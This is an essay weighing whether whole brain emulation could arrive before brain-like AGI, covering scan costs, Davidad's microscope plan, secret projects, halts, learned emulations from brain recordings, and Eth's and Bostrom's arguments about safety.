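Emulation comes before brain-like AGI only if max(U, S) + v < U + a. U is the date when researchers understand the brain's algorithms, S is the date of an adequate human brain scan, v is the time needed to build and validate the emulation, and a is the time needed to turn the algorithms into AGI. To make emulation come first, people would have to get the scan early, keep v short, make a long, or find a way to build the emulation without first understanding the algorithms.

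### A scan that waits for a theory

Two invented cases show how much the date of the scan can matter. In both, researchers understand the brain's algorithms in 2040, AGI takes another five years, and building and validating an emulation takes three.

| | Scan in 2050 | Scan in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation, max(U, S) + v | 2050 + 3 = 2053 | 2040 + 3 = 2043 |
| Brain-like AGI, U + a | 2040 + 5 = 2045 | 2040 + 5 = 2045 |

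With these numbers, emulation comes first if the scan is ready before 2042. Finishing the scan in 2030 would be no better than finishing it in 2040, since emulation would still have to wait for the theory. If v were five years instead of three, emulation would not come first however early the scan was finished.

If the scan comes early, Steven Byrnes expects whole brain emulation and brain-like AGI to arrive at nearly the same time. But the four delays he warned about could still make AGI arrive first.

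One is the work of translating a person's memories into a form that suits a chip. For example, if neurons stored part of a memory in the exact timing of their spikes and the chip's version kept only average firing rates, that part would be lost. Finding a translation that keeps everything would add to v.

Builders of AGI could also use artificial parts in place of the last few algorithms instead of waiting for them, which would shorten *a*. If this let someone finish the AGI in 2042, the 2043 emulation would arrive a year after it.

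Researchers might also find that the 2035 scan missed something, such as gene activity that helps store memories. S would then be the date of a new scan. If that were 2043, emulation would arrive in 2046, after the AGI.

Finally, an adult brain might need time to adapt to a simulated body, which would add to v. People adapt to paralysis and to losing a gland, so Byrnes thinks this may not be a huge problem.

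The missing data seems the most serious of the four. A team could preserve several brains, scan one and keep the others in case it had to start again, but the second scan might cost as much as the first.

It's also unclear who would pay to scan a human brain without a theory for using the scan. Binder thinks it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain before AGI arrives. The best reason for hope is that costs are falling. E11 Bio (2024) expects its protein barcodes, along with cheaper microscopy and more efficient software, to cut the cost of mapping whole brains at least 100-fold. Schons sees a path to a full map of a mouse brain in about five years. But a human brain is so much larger that scanning one by 2035 would require an extraordinary expansion of scanning capacity within a few years of the first mouse map.

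### One project that keeps its secrets

If a project kept its discoveries secret, outsiders couldn't use them to build AGI first. Suppose it understood the brain's algorithms in 2040 and told nobody, and outsiders took until 2050 to work them out. If a is still five years, the outsiders would have AGI in 2055, so the project could take almost 15 years to finish its emulation and still be first.

Such a lead would be hard to get and keep. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* doubts that such a project could avoid leaks for so many years, and the scale of the work makes this doubt more convincing. Binder's optimistic plan for a one-year scan uses 16,000 microscopes and 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak. Assembling the microscopes would be fairly easy, but the parts would be scarce, and suppliers would notice an order for thousands of lasers and cameras. A secret project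 would also want to hire many of the few hundred people who work on brain emulation, and their colleagues would probably wonder why they had stopped publishing.

The project would also have to keep its tools secret, not just its theory, because others could use them to copy a small piece of cortex. An outsider with a leaked staining recipe, or with the software that turns a scan into a model, might make a partial emulation without the project's other knowledge.

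Even without leaks, the project's own members would be a risk, because they would know the brain's algorithms and would have to resist building brain-like AGI until the emulation was finished. Their funders might be less patient, particularly if the emulation was running late.

Secrecy also wouldn't slow Flourish and Astera's search for the same algorithms, so a secret project would need to be well ahead of them from the start. The essay describes one situation in which a closed project would be more practical. If a company like Flourish had already found the brain's algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into powerful AI, an emulation team could use that knowledge and fill in the rest quickly. It is much easier to keep a project closed for two years than for twenty. But by then the company would be well on its way to AGI, so the team would need to have its scan ready and v would have to be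 very short.

### Six hundred thousand microscopes

The most detailed proposal for a crash programme comes from David Dalrymple, the researcher known as Davidad. He presented it in 2023 at a workshop run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies. Davidad had earlier led a collaboration to study the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. He called the proposal "a concrete plan that might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. He then discussed it with Anders Sandberg and two others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

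The plan starts from an argument about speed. People can react in a fraction of a second, so each neuron must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can drift no further than across a synapse. The rest of the signalling must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across membranes. So a scan can ignore most of what is inside a cell, including its genes, as long as it captures the membranes and synapses.

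Davidad thinks people who accept this argument often make the mistake of recording only the shapes of the membranes. A scan would also have to show how densely each kind of membrane protein covers each part of the neuron, and he expects at least dozens of kinds to matter.

The plan therefore uses expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue to 11 times its length in every direction. Researchers would tag the proteins with fluorescent markers and image the tissue with light-sheet microscopes, which light up one thin layer at a time. Meanwhile, other researchers would record the activity of living slices of human brain and of organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. After recording, they would scan the same tissue and train software to predict the activity from the scan. Finally, they would use that software to turn the scan of a whole brain into equations that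 a computer could run.

In the dialogue, Davidad worked out the cost of the microscopes. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which expansion would increase to

1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³.

He assumed that one microscope covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so imaging it all would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds. The project would need

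1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 600,000 microscopes,

which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion. Research, staff and running costs would be extra, and another participant put the whole plan at about 15 years and $500 billion.

The participants discussed whether anyone could build so many microscopes. At one per square metre, they would cover about as much floor as Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. If the price fell by a fifth every time production doubled, as it does for some manufactured goods, the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. The project could start with six microscopes, test the method on something small, and then build 60, 600 and so on.

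The estimate comes to six million microscope-years, which already looks too high, because Binder's figure for current expansion microscopy is 900,000. Doing that work in ten years would take 90,000 microscopes, which would cost $18 billion at Davidad's price. But Binder's figure covers only one round of imaging, and tagging dozens of proteins would take several.

Davidad also considered imaging the expanded brain with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. He estimated that 300 beamlines, at $10 million each, could image the brain in ten years for $3 billion if they became ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many different tags, so this cheaper plan works only if researchers can predict the proteins from the shapes of the cells. To find out whether they can, they would first have to measure the proteins in samples from every part of the brain.

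Davidad put the chance that membrane proteins would block the project at about 70 per cent, and the chance that glia, the brain's support cells, would block it at about 30 per cent. Technicians could add tags over several rounds. They could also try joining several dyes together to make multicoloured tags, though Davidad said chemistry was his weakness and he wasn't sure how plausible this was. E11 Bio's barcodes wouldn't help, because they identify cells rather than receptors.

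Another participant was more worried about the research process as a whole, because it can be hard to tell why a simulation disagrees with living tissue. Organoids would let researchers repeat the whole cycle of recording, scanning and simulating many times, which is probably the best idea in the plan. But an organoid has no behaviour to check. A simulated worm, by contrast, could be tested on whether it still remembers where it learned to find food.

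A reader raised the more basic objection that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes. The argument about speed rules out a role for slow processes in quick reactions, but not in learning, which can take hours or days. Davidad largely accepts this. He has said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and he is no longer working on uploading.

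The plan aims to build a frozen emulation from component-level understanding, avoiding U altogether. If it worked, it would be a remarkable achievement and would partly vindicate Robin Hanson, but the emulation wouldn't learn.

More money might not speed up the work, either. Asked what he would do first with a billion dollars, Davidad listed about ten projects, including two separate attempts at tagging proteins, a dedicated synchrotron beamline, robots to build microscopes, and finishing the emulation of *C. elegans*. Most of these were still research problems that nobody could be sure of solving on schedule. Binder doubts that so small a field could absorb a billion dollars quickly, and expects the money would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. He thinks spending on the scale of the AI industry's would make a difference, but doesn't expect it before AGI.

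### Building during a halt

If governments stopped AGI development, *a* could become much longer. In the invented case with the late scan, AGI was due in 2045 and emulation in 2053, so the halt would have to last eight years past 2045.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how much early spending on emulation would help in such a halt. Suppose that the halt has the same chance, h, of collapsing every month, that emulation takes T months to build, and that early spending makes it ready D months sooner than it would have been. The spending makes a difference only if the halt lasts for T months and then collapses within the next D. The calculation goes like this:

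1. The chance that the halt lasts T months is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times, which is about e^(−hT) when h is small.
2. The chance that it collapses in the D months after that is about hD.
3. The chance of both is G = hD × e^(−hT).

If h is tiny, G is small because the halt would probably have lasted anyway. If h is large, G is small because the halt has probably collapsed already. To find the value of h in between that makes G largest, set its rate of change to zero:

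dG/dh = D × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T.

The halt then lasts on average exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. Putting h = 1/T back into G gives D/(eT). For a $100 million investment, Binder uses T = 12 and D = 0.3, so the most it could add is

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

Binder cuts this to 0.3 per cent, since h is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable value. He then allows a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they were, a 10 per cent chance that international politics would permit a halt.

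The mathematics is right, but it measures the benefit of early spending, not the chance that emulation arrives during the halt. That chance is e^(−hT), which is 37 per cent when h = 1/T. If Binder's other numbers are right, a halt averaging about a year would give emulation a fair chance even without earlier investment.

T is the more doubtful number. Emulation could take only 12 months because the halt in this calculation begins after AGI exists, with AI doing most of the intellectual work. Emulation would then come before superintelligence, but not before AGI. If governments instead stopped AI at its present level, T would be decades. With Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s, T would be about 20 years, and a halt with an expected length of ten years would have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting that long.

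D would also be different. Binder's estimate of 0.3 months assumes that AGI would soon redo most of what people had achieved without it. According to his table, all the field's spending before AGI would save half a month if AGI is three years away and three months if it is 20 years away. These figures are guesses, and they don't apply to a halt that starts before AGI, because there would be no AGI to redo the work. If early spending shortened a 20-year project by two years, the formula would give a maximum gain of nearly 4 per cent.

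The calculation also assumes that work on emulation has no effect on h. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter argued that people should fund emulation once they had banned AGI research. The essay's author replied, "But WBE research is AGI research." The author expects a long halt to be hard to maintain because people will keep finding powerful new algorithms, and thinks emulation research would produce more of them.

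A small amount of this would cancel the benefit. With the spending, the chance of finishing in time is e^(−hT). Without it, the chance is e^(−h(T + D)). If the spending also raised h by a fraction D/T, the two chances would be equal. For Binder's numbers, D/T is 0.3 ÷ 12, or 2.5 per cent. So if the early spending raised the chance of collapse each month from 8 per cent to 8.2 per cent, it would not improve the chance of finishing in time.

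A halt might also fail to cover the right research. Governments could limit large training runs fairly easily, since those need huge data centres. Stopping a few theorists from studying the cortex and testing their ideas on small models would be much harder, and Byrnes thinks it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also expects people developing new kinds of AI to present their work as a safe alternative to language models, and to sincerely believe it. The essay agrees that nobody can stop conceptual research completely, but argues that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could slow it a lot by making people afraid to share their work.

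A halt that stopped only large training runs would therefore hold back de novo AI while researchers kept working towards U. It might also delay brain-like AGI, if training it required a large data centre. Otherwise, brain-like AGI could be the first AGI, and the halt would have done little to help emulation come first.

### AI that does some of the neuroscience

AI can speed up neuroscience without being AGI. In the 2023 dialogue, Davidad ranked the parts of his plan by how soon AI could help with them. The easiest was tracing neurons through images, where deep learning had already made a substantial difference by 2017. Modelling how a mapped nervous system behaves was next, followed by getting more information from each microscope image and then designing the microscopes. He thought the hardest part would be running the factories that make them and dealing with breakdowns.

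This order helps emulation in one way and hurts it in another. Better tracing helps emulators far more than builders of brain-like AGI, who don't need a map of a whole brain. But the slowest steps are physical, and emulation has more of them. Once researchers understand the brain's algorithms, turning them into AGI mostly takes programming and training, which today's AI is already good at helping with. Testing an emulation, however, requires comparing it with living animals, and automating the experiments doesn't make the animals learn faster.

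AI could therefore shorten *a* more than *v*. In the invented case with the early scan, emulation arrived in 2043 and AGI in 2045. If AI reduced *a* from five years to one, but *v* only from three to two, AGI would arrive in 2041 and emulation in 2042.

Emulation would be more likely to come first if AI were good at laboratory work but poor at theory. Robots could grow and test millions of neurons to find the rules by which neurons change. Researchers would then understand the brain's components well before its algorithms, as Hanson's route requires. But the AI of 2026 is much better at mathematics and software than at running a laboratory.

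AI could also help find mistakes. Sandberg suggested a test he called a "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial network whose computation they already knew, convert it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional piece of virtual tissue and simulate a scan of it. They would then try to recover the original network from the simulated scan. AI could run this test thousands of times without a microscope, which might shorten v. But the test can only reveal problems with signals that the researchers thought to include.

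A participant in the dialogue feared that a project could keep adjusting parameters endlessly even with good AI assistants, because a flexible model can fit the data very well and still be wrong. Working out what kind of signal is missing would still require a deep understanding of the brain. An AI with that understanding would be useful to emulators, but it would probably also be good at discovering how the brain learns.

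### If AGI does the rest

Binder also estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. AI could then trace the neurons and design the experiments almost for free, but three slow physical jobs would remain:

- Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning, emulating and checking at least one mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
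- Scanning the human brain and reconstructing it would take another 2 to 4 months.

These steps mostly have to happen one after another, so the total is 7 to 20 months. Binder summarizes the time needed as about six months if everything goes right the first time and more than a year if it doesn't. He doubts that even a superintelligence could find a way to scan a living brain in enough detail.

The shorter end of this range seems too optimistic. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan, while the world makes only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Factories would have to expand enormously while the neuron and mouse experiments were still going on. Checking that an emulation stays sane would also take about two and a half months for each year it lives through, even at Binder's top speed of five times a human's.

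In this scenario, AGI would come before whole brain emulation, but brain-like AGI might not. On Binder's schedule, though, researchers would take 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change, and the mouse and human stages would take at least four more months. An AI that could write and test programs quickly might use those last months to build brain-like AGI, if anybody still wanted it.

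## Could an emulation learned from brain recordings arrive sooner?

So far, every route to emulation has needed a scan of a human brain, and scanning one quickly might take tens of thousands of microscopes. Some people hope to avoid most of the scanning and neuroscience by training a neural network to imitate a brain. If this worked, the result would be a learned emulation.

In the simplest version, researchers would record a person's brain activity and behaviour for a long time, along with what the person sees and hears. They would then train a network, F, to predict what comes next:

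x(t+1) ≈ F(x(t), s(t)),

where x is recent brain activity and behaviour, and s is the input to the senses. Once F predicted well, they would stop giving it recordings and feed its own predictions back in as the next x. The network would then carry on by itself, ideally as the person would have. When someone suggested this to Steven Byrnes in 2021, they expected it to work before anyone built AGI that wasn't based on the brain.

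### From better AI to a copied mouse

The idea began as a way to improve AI. Gwern, who writes about AI under a pen name, calls it brain imitation learning and, in *WBE and DRL* (2018), credited it to an online commenter called starspawn0. Data on where human drivers look could help a network learning to drive discover which parts of a scene matter. Recordings of brain activity might give richer hints. Researchers could show the same pictures to many people and train one network to match each person's brain activity in turn, so that it gradually learned what their brains have in common.

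Gwern wanted to capture the general method that each brain uses in a slightly different form, not to copy a particular person. Gwern thought such a network could plausibly reach AGI long before emulation arrived, because it wouldn't require scanning and simulating a whole brain.

Gwern's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (2023), does aim to emulate particular people. Each brain region gets its own module, which learns to reproduce data from that region. Together, the modules also learn to reproduce measurements of the whole brain, such as electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Researchers would first train the modules on many brains, then adapt them to one person by scanning only the regions that make that person different.

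Gwern points out that the data for this are poor. Single-neuron recordings may come from one mouse, scalp recordings from another and wiring from a third, and some regions have hardly any data. Gwern hopes that people differ by only "a few megabytes of personal history". By the earlier estimate, a full description of one person's synapses takes about 2,000 terabytes, hundreds of millions of times more. Much of that may be predictable from other brains, but nobody knows how much.

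Gwern also belonged to a group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" at a 2023 workshop on emulation. Another member described its plan in a comment on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*:

1. Put cameras and sensors all over a mouse laboratory, including on the mice.
2. Build a simulation of the laboratory, with a virtual mouse body in it.
3. Train a network to control the virtual body until it behaves like the real mouse.
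4. Train a second network to predict the first one's parameters from a scan of the mouse's brain.
5. Combine the two, so that they can use whatever data are available about a new animal.

The fourth step looks the hardest. Each mouse that researchers both track and scan gives the second network only one example, and the network would presumably need a great many. If the first full map of a mouse brain costs a few hundred million dollars, scanning that many mice would require much cruder scans. Two controllers can also produce the same behaviour with very different parameters, which would leave the second network with no consistent answer to learn. In a 2023 proposal, Gwern partly answers this objection by arguing that networks that seem to have nothing in common are often almost the same once their units are matched correctly.

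### Why imitation might be quick

The main argument for learned emulation comes from distillation, in which engineers train a student network to imitate one that is already trained. This usually takes less data than training from scratch. An ordinary label for a picture gives only the right answer, such as "dog". The student can learn more from each picture because the trained network's output also shows that "wolf" was a fairly likely answer and "bus" was not.

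A human brain is also a trained network, and people already distil it to some extent. The member of the lo-fi group argued that engineers who train AI on captioned pictures are partly copying the visual systems of the people who wrote the captions. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) goes further, proposing that models trained only to predict behaviour and mental states can become increasingly accurate copies of an animal, given enough data.

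Distillation works so well partly because engineers can give the original network any input they like, as often as they like, and read its outputs exactly. Nobody can do this with a brain. Researchers get noisy readings from a small part of it, in whatever situations the person happens to be in. The efficiency of distillation is therefore a reason to try the idea, but it provides little evidence of how much brain data would be enough.

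### How well can models predict a brain?

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OmniMouse*, using one of the largest collections of single-neuron recordings. The collection covers more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice, which ran on a wheel while watching films, photographs and moving patterns. The 323 sessions produced over 150 billion measurements, or about 65,000 per neuron. At 6 to 14 measurements a second, that is one to three hours of recording for each neuron.

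In one test, the model was given one second of activity and predicted the next second for 3,072 neurons. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.25 with the neurons' actual activity, where 1 would be perfect. When the model was also given the film, the correlation rose to 0.34. Squaring these numbers suggests that the model accounted for very roughly 6 and 12 per cent of the variation. This is far from being able to predict a mouse's behaviour a week ahead, though even a perfect emulation wouldn't score 1, because a neuron responds differently each time a mouse watches the same film.

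More data improved the forecasts, but slowly. With a small version of the model, going from 8 sessions to 323 raised the forecasting score from 0.18 to 0.22. Larger versions reached 0.25, but increasing the network from 80 million to 300 million parameters didn't raise the score further. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits these models. They speculate that much larger datasets could lead to sudden new abilities, as happened with language models.

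The model did better at inferring behaviour from brain activity, with an average correlation of 0.77. But the behaviour was limited to gaze direction, pupil size and running speed, and Willeke and colleagues don't know whether the approach would work for anything more complex. They also tested the model on new recordings from mice already in the training data. The earlier model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* is better evidence that what a model learns from some animals can carry over to others, though it too needed some retraining for each mouse.

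One second is also a very short forecast. According to the Kempner Institute's *Forecasting the Brain*, which describes a model called POCO, researchers have done little work on predicting activity even several seconds ahead. Most models are built to interpret recordings or decode behaviour from them instead.

Models of human brains have to use coarser data. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound, at 70 times the resolution of similar models. The model learns from brain scans that track blood flow, so each reading averages over a great many neurons. Predicting the brain's response is also different from predicting what the person will think or do afterwards.

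Making ordinary AI models bigger won't necessarily close the gap between them and the brain. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* compared over 600 models with eight sets of brain data. For every recording method, models with more training matched the brain better, but only up to a point.

### What the recordings miss

Byrnes raised several objections to the 2021 suggestion, including one about memory. If someone was kissed at school but never thinks about it while the equipment is running, the recordings contain no trace of the kiss, so F can't learn that memory. Byrnes thinks the only way to recover it is to slice up the brain and look at the synapses. The lo-fi group and Gwern both include some scanning in their plans, which could help, but the more a plan depends on scans to recover memories, the less time it saves.

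Another objection is that human motives depend heavily on signals such as pain, hunger and hormone levels. The brain handles many of these in places that are hard to record, including the brainstem and deeply folded parts of the cortex. A network trained without these signals might talk like the person whose brain was recorded but lack much of what makes that person kind.

In mice, researchers can reach these places. Leiden University (2025) reported that twelve laboratories had recorded half a million neurons over seven years, in 279 regions that make up 95 per cent of the brain's volume. But that total, pooled from many animals, is less than 1 per cent of the number of neurons in one mouse brain. For humans, a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thought that ultrasound, which can already map blood vessels throughout the head, might eventually pick out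 single neurons if combined with gene therapy. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* expects recordings that detailed to remain infeasible in humans.

Byrnes accepts that training might fill some of the gaps. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned something about how people think without any brain data. But Byrnes sees little reason for AI developers to use brain recordings, and this is the objection that matters most for which technology arrives first. If neural networks can reach AGI by imitating people, developers already have what Byrnes called 100,000 years of YouTube videos to train them on, and brain recordings are scarce and expensive by comparison. If neural networks are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI, adding brain recordings won't fix them.

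That seems a bit too strong, because a small amount of unusual data can sometimes teach a model something that videos can't. Researchers are already trying a version of this with "brain-tuning", which adjusts a language model so that its internal activity looks more like recorded brain activity (Toneva, 2026, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*). But brain-tuning starts with a model that learned almost everything from text.

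### Filling the gaps with something else

Even if training fills every gap, it may do so with methods the brain doesn't use, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns. For example, a substitute for the way synapses change overnight might fit the recordings well but behave differently from the brain in situations the recordings didn't cover. The more a project relies on training, the less reason there is to assume the result shares the person's values.

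The essay's author also worries that such a project would show AI companies how to turn a partial brain emulation into something more capable and less human, and that the companies could then take those changes further.

Small differences matter more once F runs on its own output, because each prediction becomes part of the evidence for the next. As a crude illustration, suppose F has a fixed chance every second of making an error it can't recover from. The table shows how small that chance must be for F to have even odds of lasting a given time, and how many separate examples of that length a year of continuous recording contains.

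| Time | Highest tolerable chance of failure per second | Examples in a year of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.3 in 100 | About 1 million |
| One day | 8 in a million | 365 |
| Six months | 4 in 100 million | 2 |

Real errors would be more complicated than this. Brains correct many of their own mistakes, and a copy can diverge from the original while remaining a plausible version of the same person. In the 2026 discussion of the essay, one commenter suggested that errors resembling random noise in each neuron might cancel out. The essay's author expected worse errors, with whole parts of the brain's activity missing or distorted. For example, the copy might fail to form new concepts or not dread things it should.

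The problem in the last column is harder to overcome. Researchers can learn a lot about how someone finishes a sentence from a year of recordings, but those recordings contain only two examples of how the person changes over six months. Pooling many people's recordings would help researchers learn what people have in common, but it would help much less with how one particular person develops.

### Is a thirty-second person an emulation?

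The same commenter proposed aiming for "t-humans", the commenter's term for copies that are accurate only for a limited time. A project would start with a few seconds and try to extend the time. Even short-lived copies might be useful in an arrangement known as HCH, in which each copy works briefly on a question, hands parts of it to fresh copies and combines their answers.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a t-human would be an emulation only if its internal workings also matched the brain's. Otherwise it would be a simulation, however long it lasted. A copy that lasts thirty seconds reaches only the easiest of the three finish lines, since it doesn't have to learn. One that lasts a day has to remember breakfast at dinner, which it might do by keeping a record of the day and rereading it, as a language model can. Lasting six months is harder, because in that time people learn new skills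 and change their minds about things. The essay's author thinks a copy that stayed accurate for six months would be nearly as hard to make as one that lasted indefinitely, and for practical purposes it could probably be called an emulation.

The commenter and the author discussed how long such copies would need to last for a large team of them to "save the world" within five years. The author was quite sceptical about copies that last two minutes or even half an hour, began to find the idea plausible at five to ten hours, and thought a month would probably be enough. These were guesses. To improve them, the author suggested finding a scientist who took six months to solve a problem, and asking whether colleagues could have finished the work in another four and a half months if the scientist had handed it over after three, with the best notes the scientist could write. A team of copies that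 last thirty seconds would have to hand over work like this nearly 3,000 times a day.

The essay compares the usefulness of a one-minute human to that of a modern language model. That now seems generous to the human, because AI agents can finish day-long jobs. The commenter's best case for t-humans was that Alice might reasonably trust a two-week copy of herself to make decisions she would agree with, even if an AI could do the work faster. The author doubted that this would help with thirty-second copies, because they wouldn't have time to tell good work from bad.

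### Which would come first?

A learned emulation could in principle change the order, because it doesn't have to wait until researchers understand the brain's algorithms (U) or have a full scan (S). It needs good enough recordings instead, and these may come fairly soon for small animals. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* acknowledges that models with few assumptions about biology could, at least in theory, do well for such animals. A young zebrafish seems a reasonable candidate, since researchers can already record most of its brain.

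The coarse recordings that people can make of human brains are unlikely to be enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is very sceptical that anyone could infer the brain's update rules from them, because many different rules would produce the same averaged recordings. The memo also expects distilled emulations to lose out to purpose-built AI in cognitive work, so companies would have little commercial reason to perfect them.

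Groups that record brains for emulation may have a reason to build something else with the same data. A directory entry for Netholabs, a British startup that records animals' brains and behaviour over long periods, lists the company's ultimate goal as working out how to scale up to emulation and mind uploading in humans. On another page, Netholabs describes itself as "building general intelligence at biological efficiency" and promises more efficient AI and more capable robots in the near term.

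Gwern's plan for uploading would also produce AI first. The plan is to train a general model on as many brains as possible, then adapt it to one person. A general model good enough to be adapted this way might already be an AGI that had learned the brain's methods without anyone understanding them.

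## Would trying to make emulation come first help or harm?

Most routes to emulation pass close to brain-like AGI, so a project that set out to build emulations first could easily help someone build brain-like AGI instead. People who want emulation first because they think it's safer have to weigh the chance of getting an emulated person against the chance of speeding up something they consider more dangerous.

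### What an emulated person could do

In 2017 Eth made a detailed case for emulation, starting with the difficulty of giving de novo AI good values. Programmers would have to find a way to make an AI pursue any chosen set of values, and then explain values like fairness and happiness in terms it understood. A faithful copy of a decent person would already have those values. Small copying errors might be tolerable, since brains cope with small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people.

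Eth also thought a bad emulation would be easier to stop than a bad de novo AI, because seven billion human-level minds already existed and none had taken over the world. An emulation might try to improve its own code, but the brain's messy design would probably slow it down and give people time to step in.

The main benefit would come when somebody built a more powerful AI, because emulations of clever, ethical people could work on making it safe and could teach it human values by judging its behaviour much faster than biological people can. Eth used Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times as fast as humans. Hanson also expects them to be more patient and make fewer mistakes than most people today. But in his scenario the market selects emulations that are profitable workers, which may not favour the most ethical people. Eth also worried that fierce competition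 might lead firms to skimp on safety.

A lot depends on how fast the emulations run. A team running at 1,000 times human speed would do almost three years of thinking in a day. Binder expects early emulations to run at no more than five times human speed, at which a team would do five days of thinking in a day.

Other people hope to study emulations rather than employ them. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment* suggests that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature enough to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Binder doubts that this requires emulation, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people instead of scanning their brains, which would kill them. But a system can know what people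 value without caring about it, and proponents hope that an emulation would care.

### Bostrom's objections and Eth's reply

Nick Bostrom objects to a push for emulation partly because the work could spill over into brain-like AGI, which he ranked as the least safe of the three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his article for The Conversation, he compared the builders of brain-like AGI to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers, because they could succeed without fully understanding what they had made. He preferred a mathematical approach, which would force programmers to understand their AI deeply and might let them prove theorems about its behavior.

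Engineers train today's de novo AI systems, such as large language models, instead of deriving them from a theory, and can't explain in detail how they work. The safety gap between de novo AI and brain-like AGI may therefore be smaller than Bostrom's comparison suggests.

His other objection applies even if the push succeeds. AI can eventually become more powerful than emulations, so people would still face a second transition, from emulation to AI. If de novo AI came first, they would face only one dangerous transition. Bostrom also thought it might be better for superintelligence to arrive later, because people would have more time to learn how to control it. Someone confident that emulation would come first anyway might therefore have no reason to hurry it.

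Eth agrees that the second transition would probably be the more dangerous one, but thinks emulations would make it safer. Suppose that w is the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive, d is the risk if biological humans build de novo AGI, and d′ is the risk if emulations build it. Emulation first is safer if

w + (1 − w)d′ < d.

If w were 5 per cent and d were 30 per cent, emulations would only have to reduce the risk from de novo AGI to about 26 per cent. That seems achievable if they are faithful copies of careful people and can think faster than anyone else. Bostrom himself used similar reasoning about biology. He thought that perhaps the most attractive path was to enhance human intelligence first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of AI, even if this made AI arrive somewhat earlier.

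However, the inequality assumes that people can choose which technology comes first. A push for emulation only changes the odds. Suppose that it makes emulation more likely to come first by e and brain-like AGI more likely to come first by b, in both cases at the expense of de novo AGI. If R is the total risk on each path, the push reduces risk only if

e(R_de novo − R_emulation) > b(R_brain-like − R_de novo).

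With invented risks of 20 per cent for emulation, 30 per cent for de novo AGI and 40 per cent for brain-like AGI, trying to make emulation come first helps only if e is larger than b. But e is probably smaller, because emulation needs a scan and a long period of testing that brain-like AGI doesn't. Eth supported speeding up emulation only if doing so didn't make brain-like AGI any more likely to come first, which is a stricter condition than the formula's.

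### Probes inside a living brain

Eth thought that one technology, nanoscale neural probes, might meet this condition. These tiny devices, which nobody has built, would work inside a living brain and record many chemical signals from every neuron in a large circuit at once. Eth argued that people building brain-like AGI might manage without them, but that emulation would probably need them, because brain slices and neurons in a dish don't show how cells behave in a living brain.

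The probes would also help brain-like AGI, and might bring it forward relative to de novo AGI. Eth expected this to matter less, because emulation and brain-like AGI would probably arrive close together, with de novo AGI further away in time. Speeding up emulation and brain-like AGI by a few years each would be more likely to change which of those two came first than whether brain-like AGI came before de novo AGI.

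That was a reasonable guess in 2017, but de novo AI is now so far ahead that the probes might arrive too late to affect either race. The probes might also make emulations quicker to test, but they would be excellent tools for discovering how the brain learns, and an earlier discovery would leave less time to get a scan ready.

Eth preferred speeding up safer technologies to slowing down risky ones. Relatively few people were working on the safer technologies, so each extra person could make more of a difference. Calls to slow the risky ones might cause a backlash, or persuade only the most careful researchers to stop.

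### Harmful until the last step

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* is much more negative. Its author agrees that a true human emulation would be very useful, because it could make itself more intelligent and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone. This would probably be worth the considerable risks. But partial emulations would come first, and AI developers could build on them. The author describes a "knee curve" in which solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad, while solving nearly all of them would be great.

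The author thinks AI safety research followed the same pattern. People who avoided working in public on the ideas behind AGI never found out how to make it safe. Those who did work on them also failed, and they sped up AI, though the essay gives no estimate of how much.

The knee curve isn't enough on its own to show that the research is a bad bet. Suppose that full success would be ten times as good as a partial result would be bad. If p is the chance of full success, the research is worth doing when

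10p > 1 − p,

so p has to be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The argument therefore also needs full success to be unlikely. The author thinks it is, because an emulation would have to get a great many features of the brain right before it was safe even to run, and missing some of them could leave it without humane values. A project that made progress would be much more likely to get stuck partway. The costs and unsolved problems described earlier support this, at least for a project that has to finish before AGI. The author admits to having formed these opinions recently and to being far from an expert in neuroscience.

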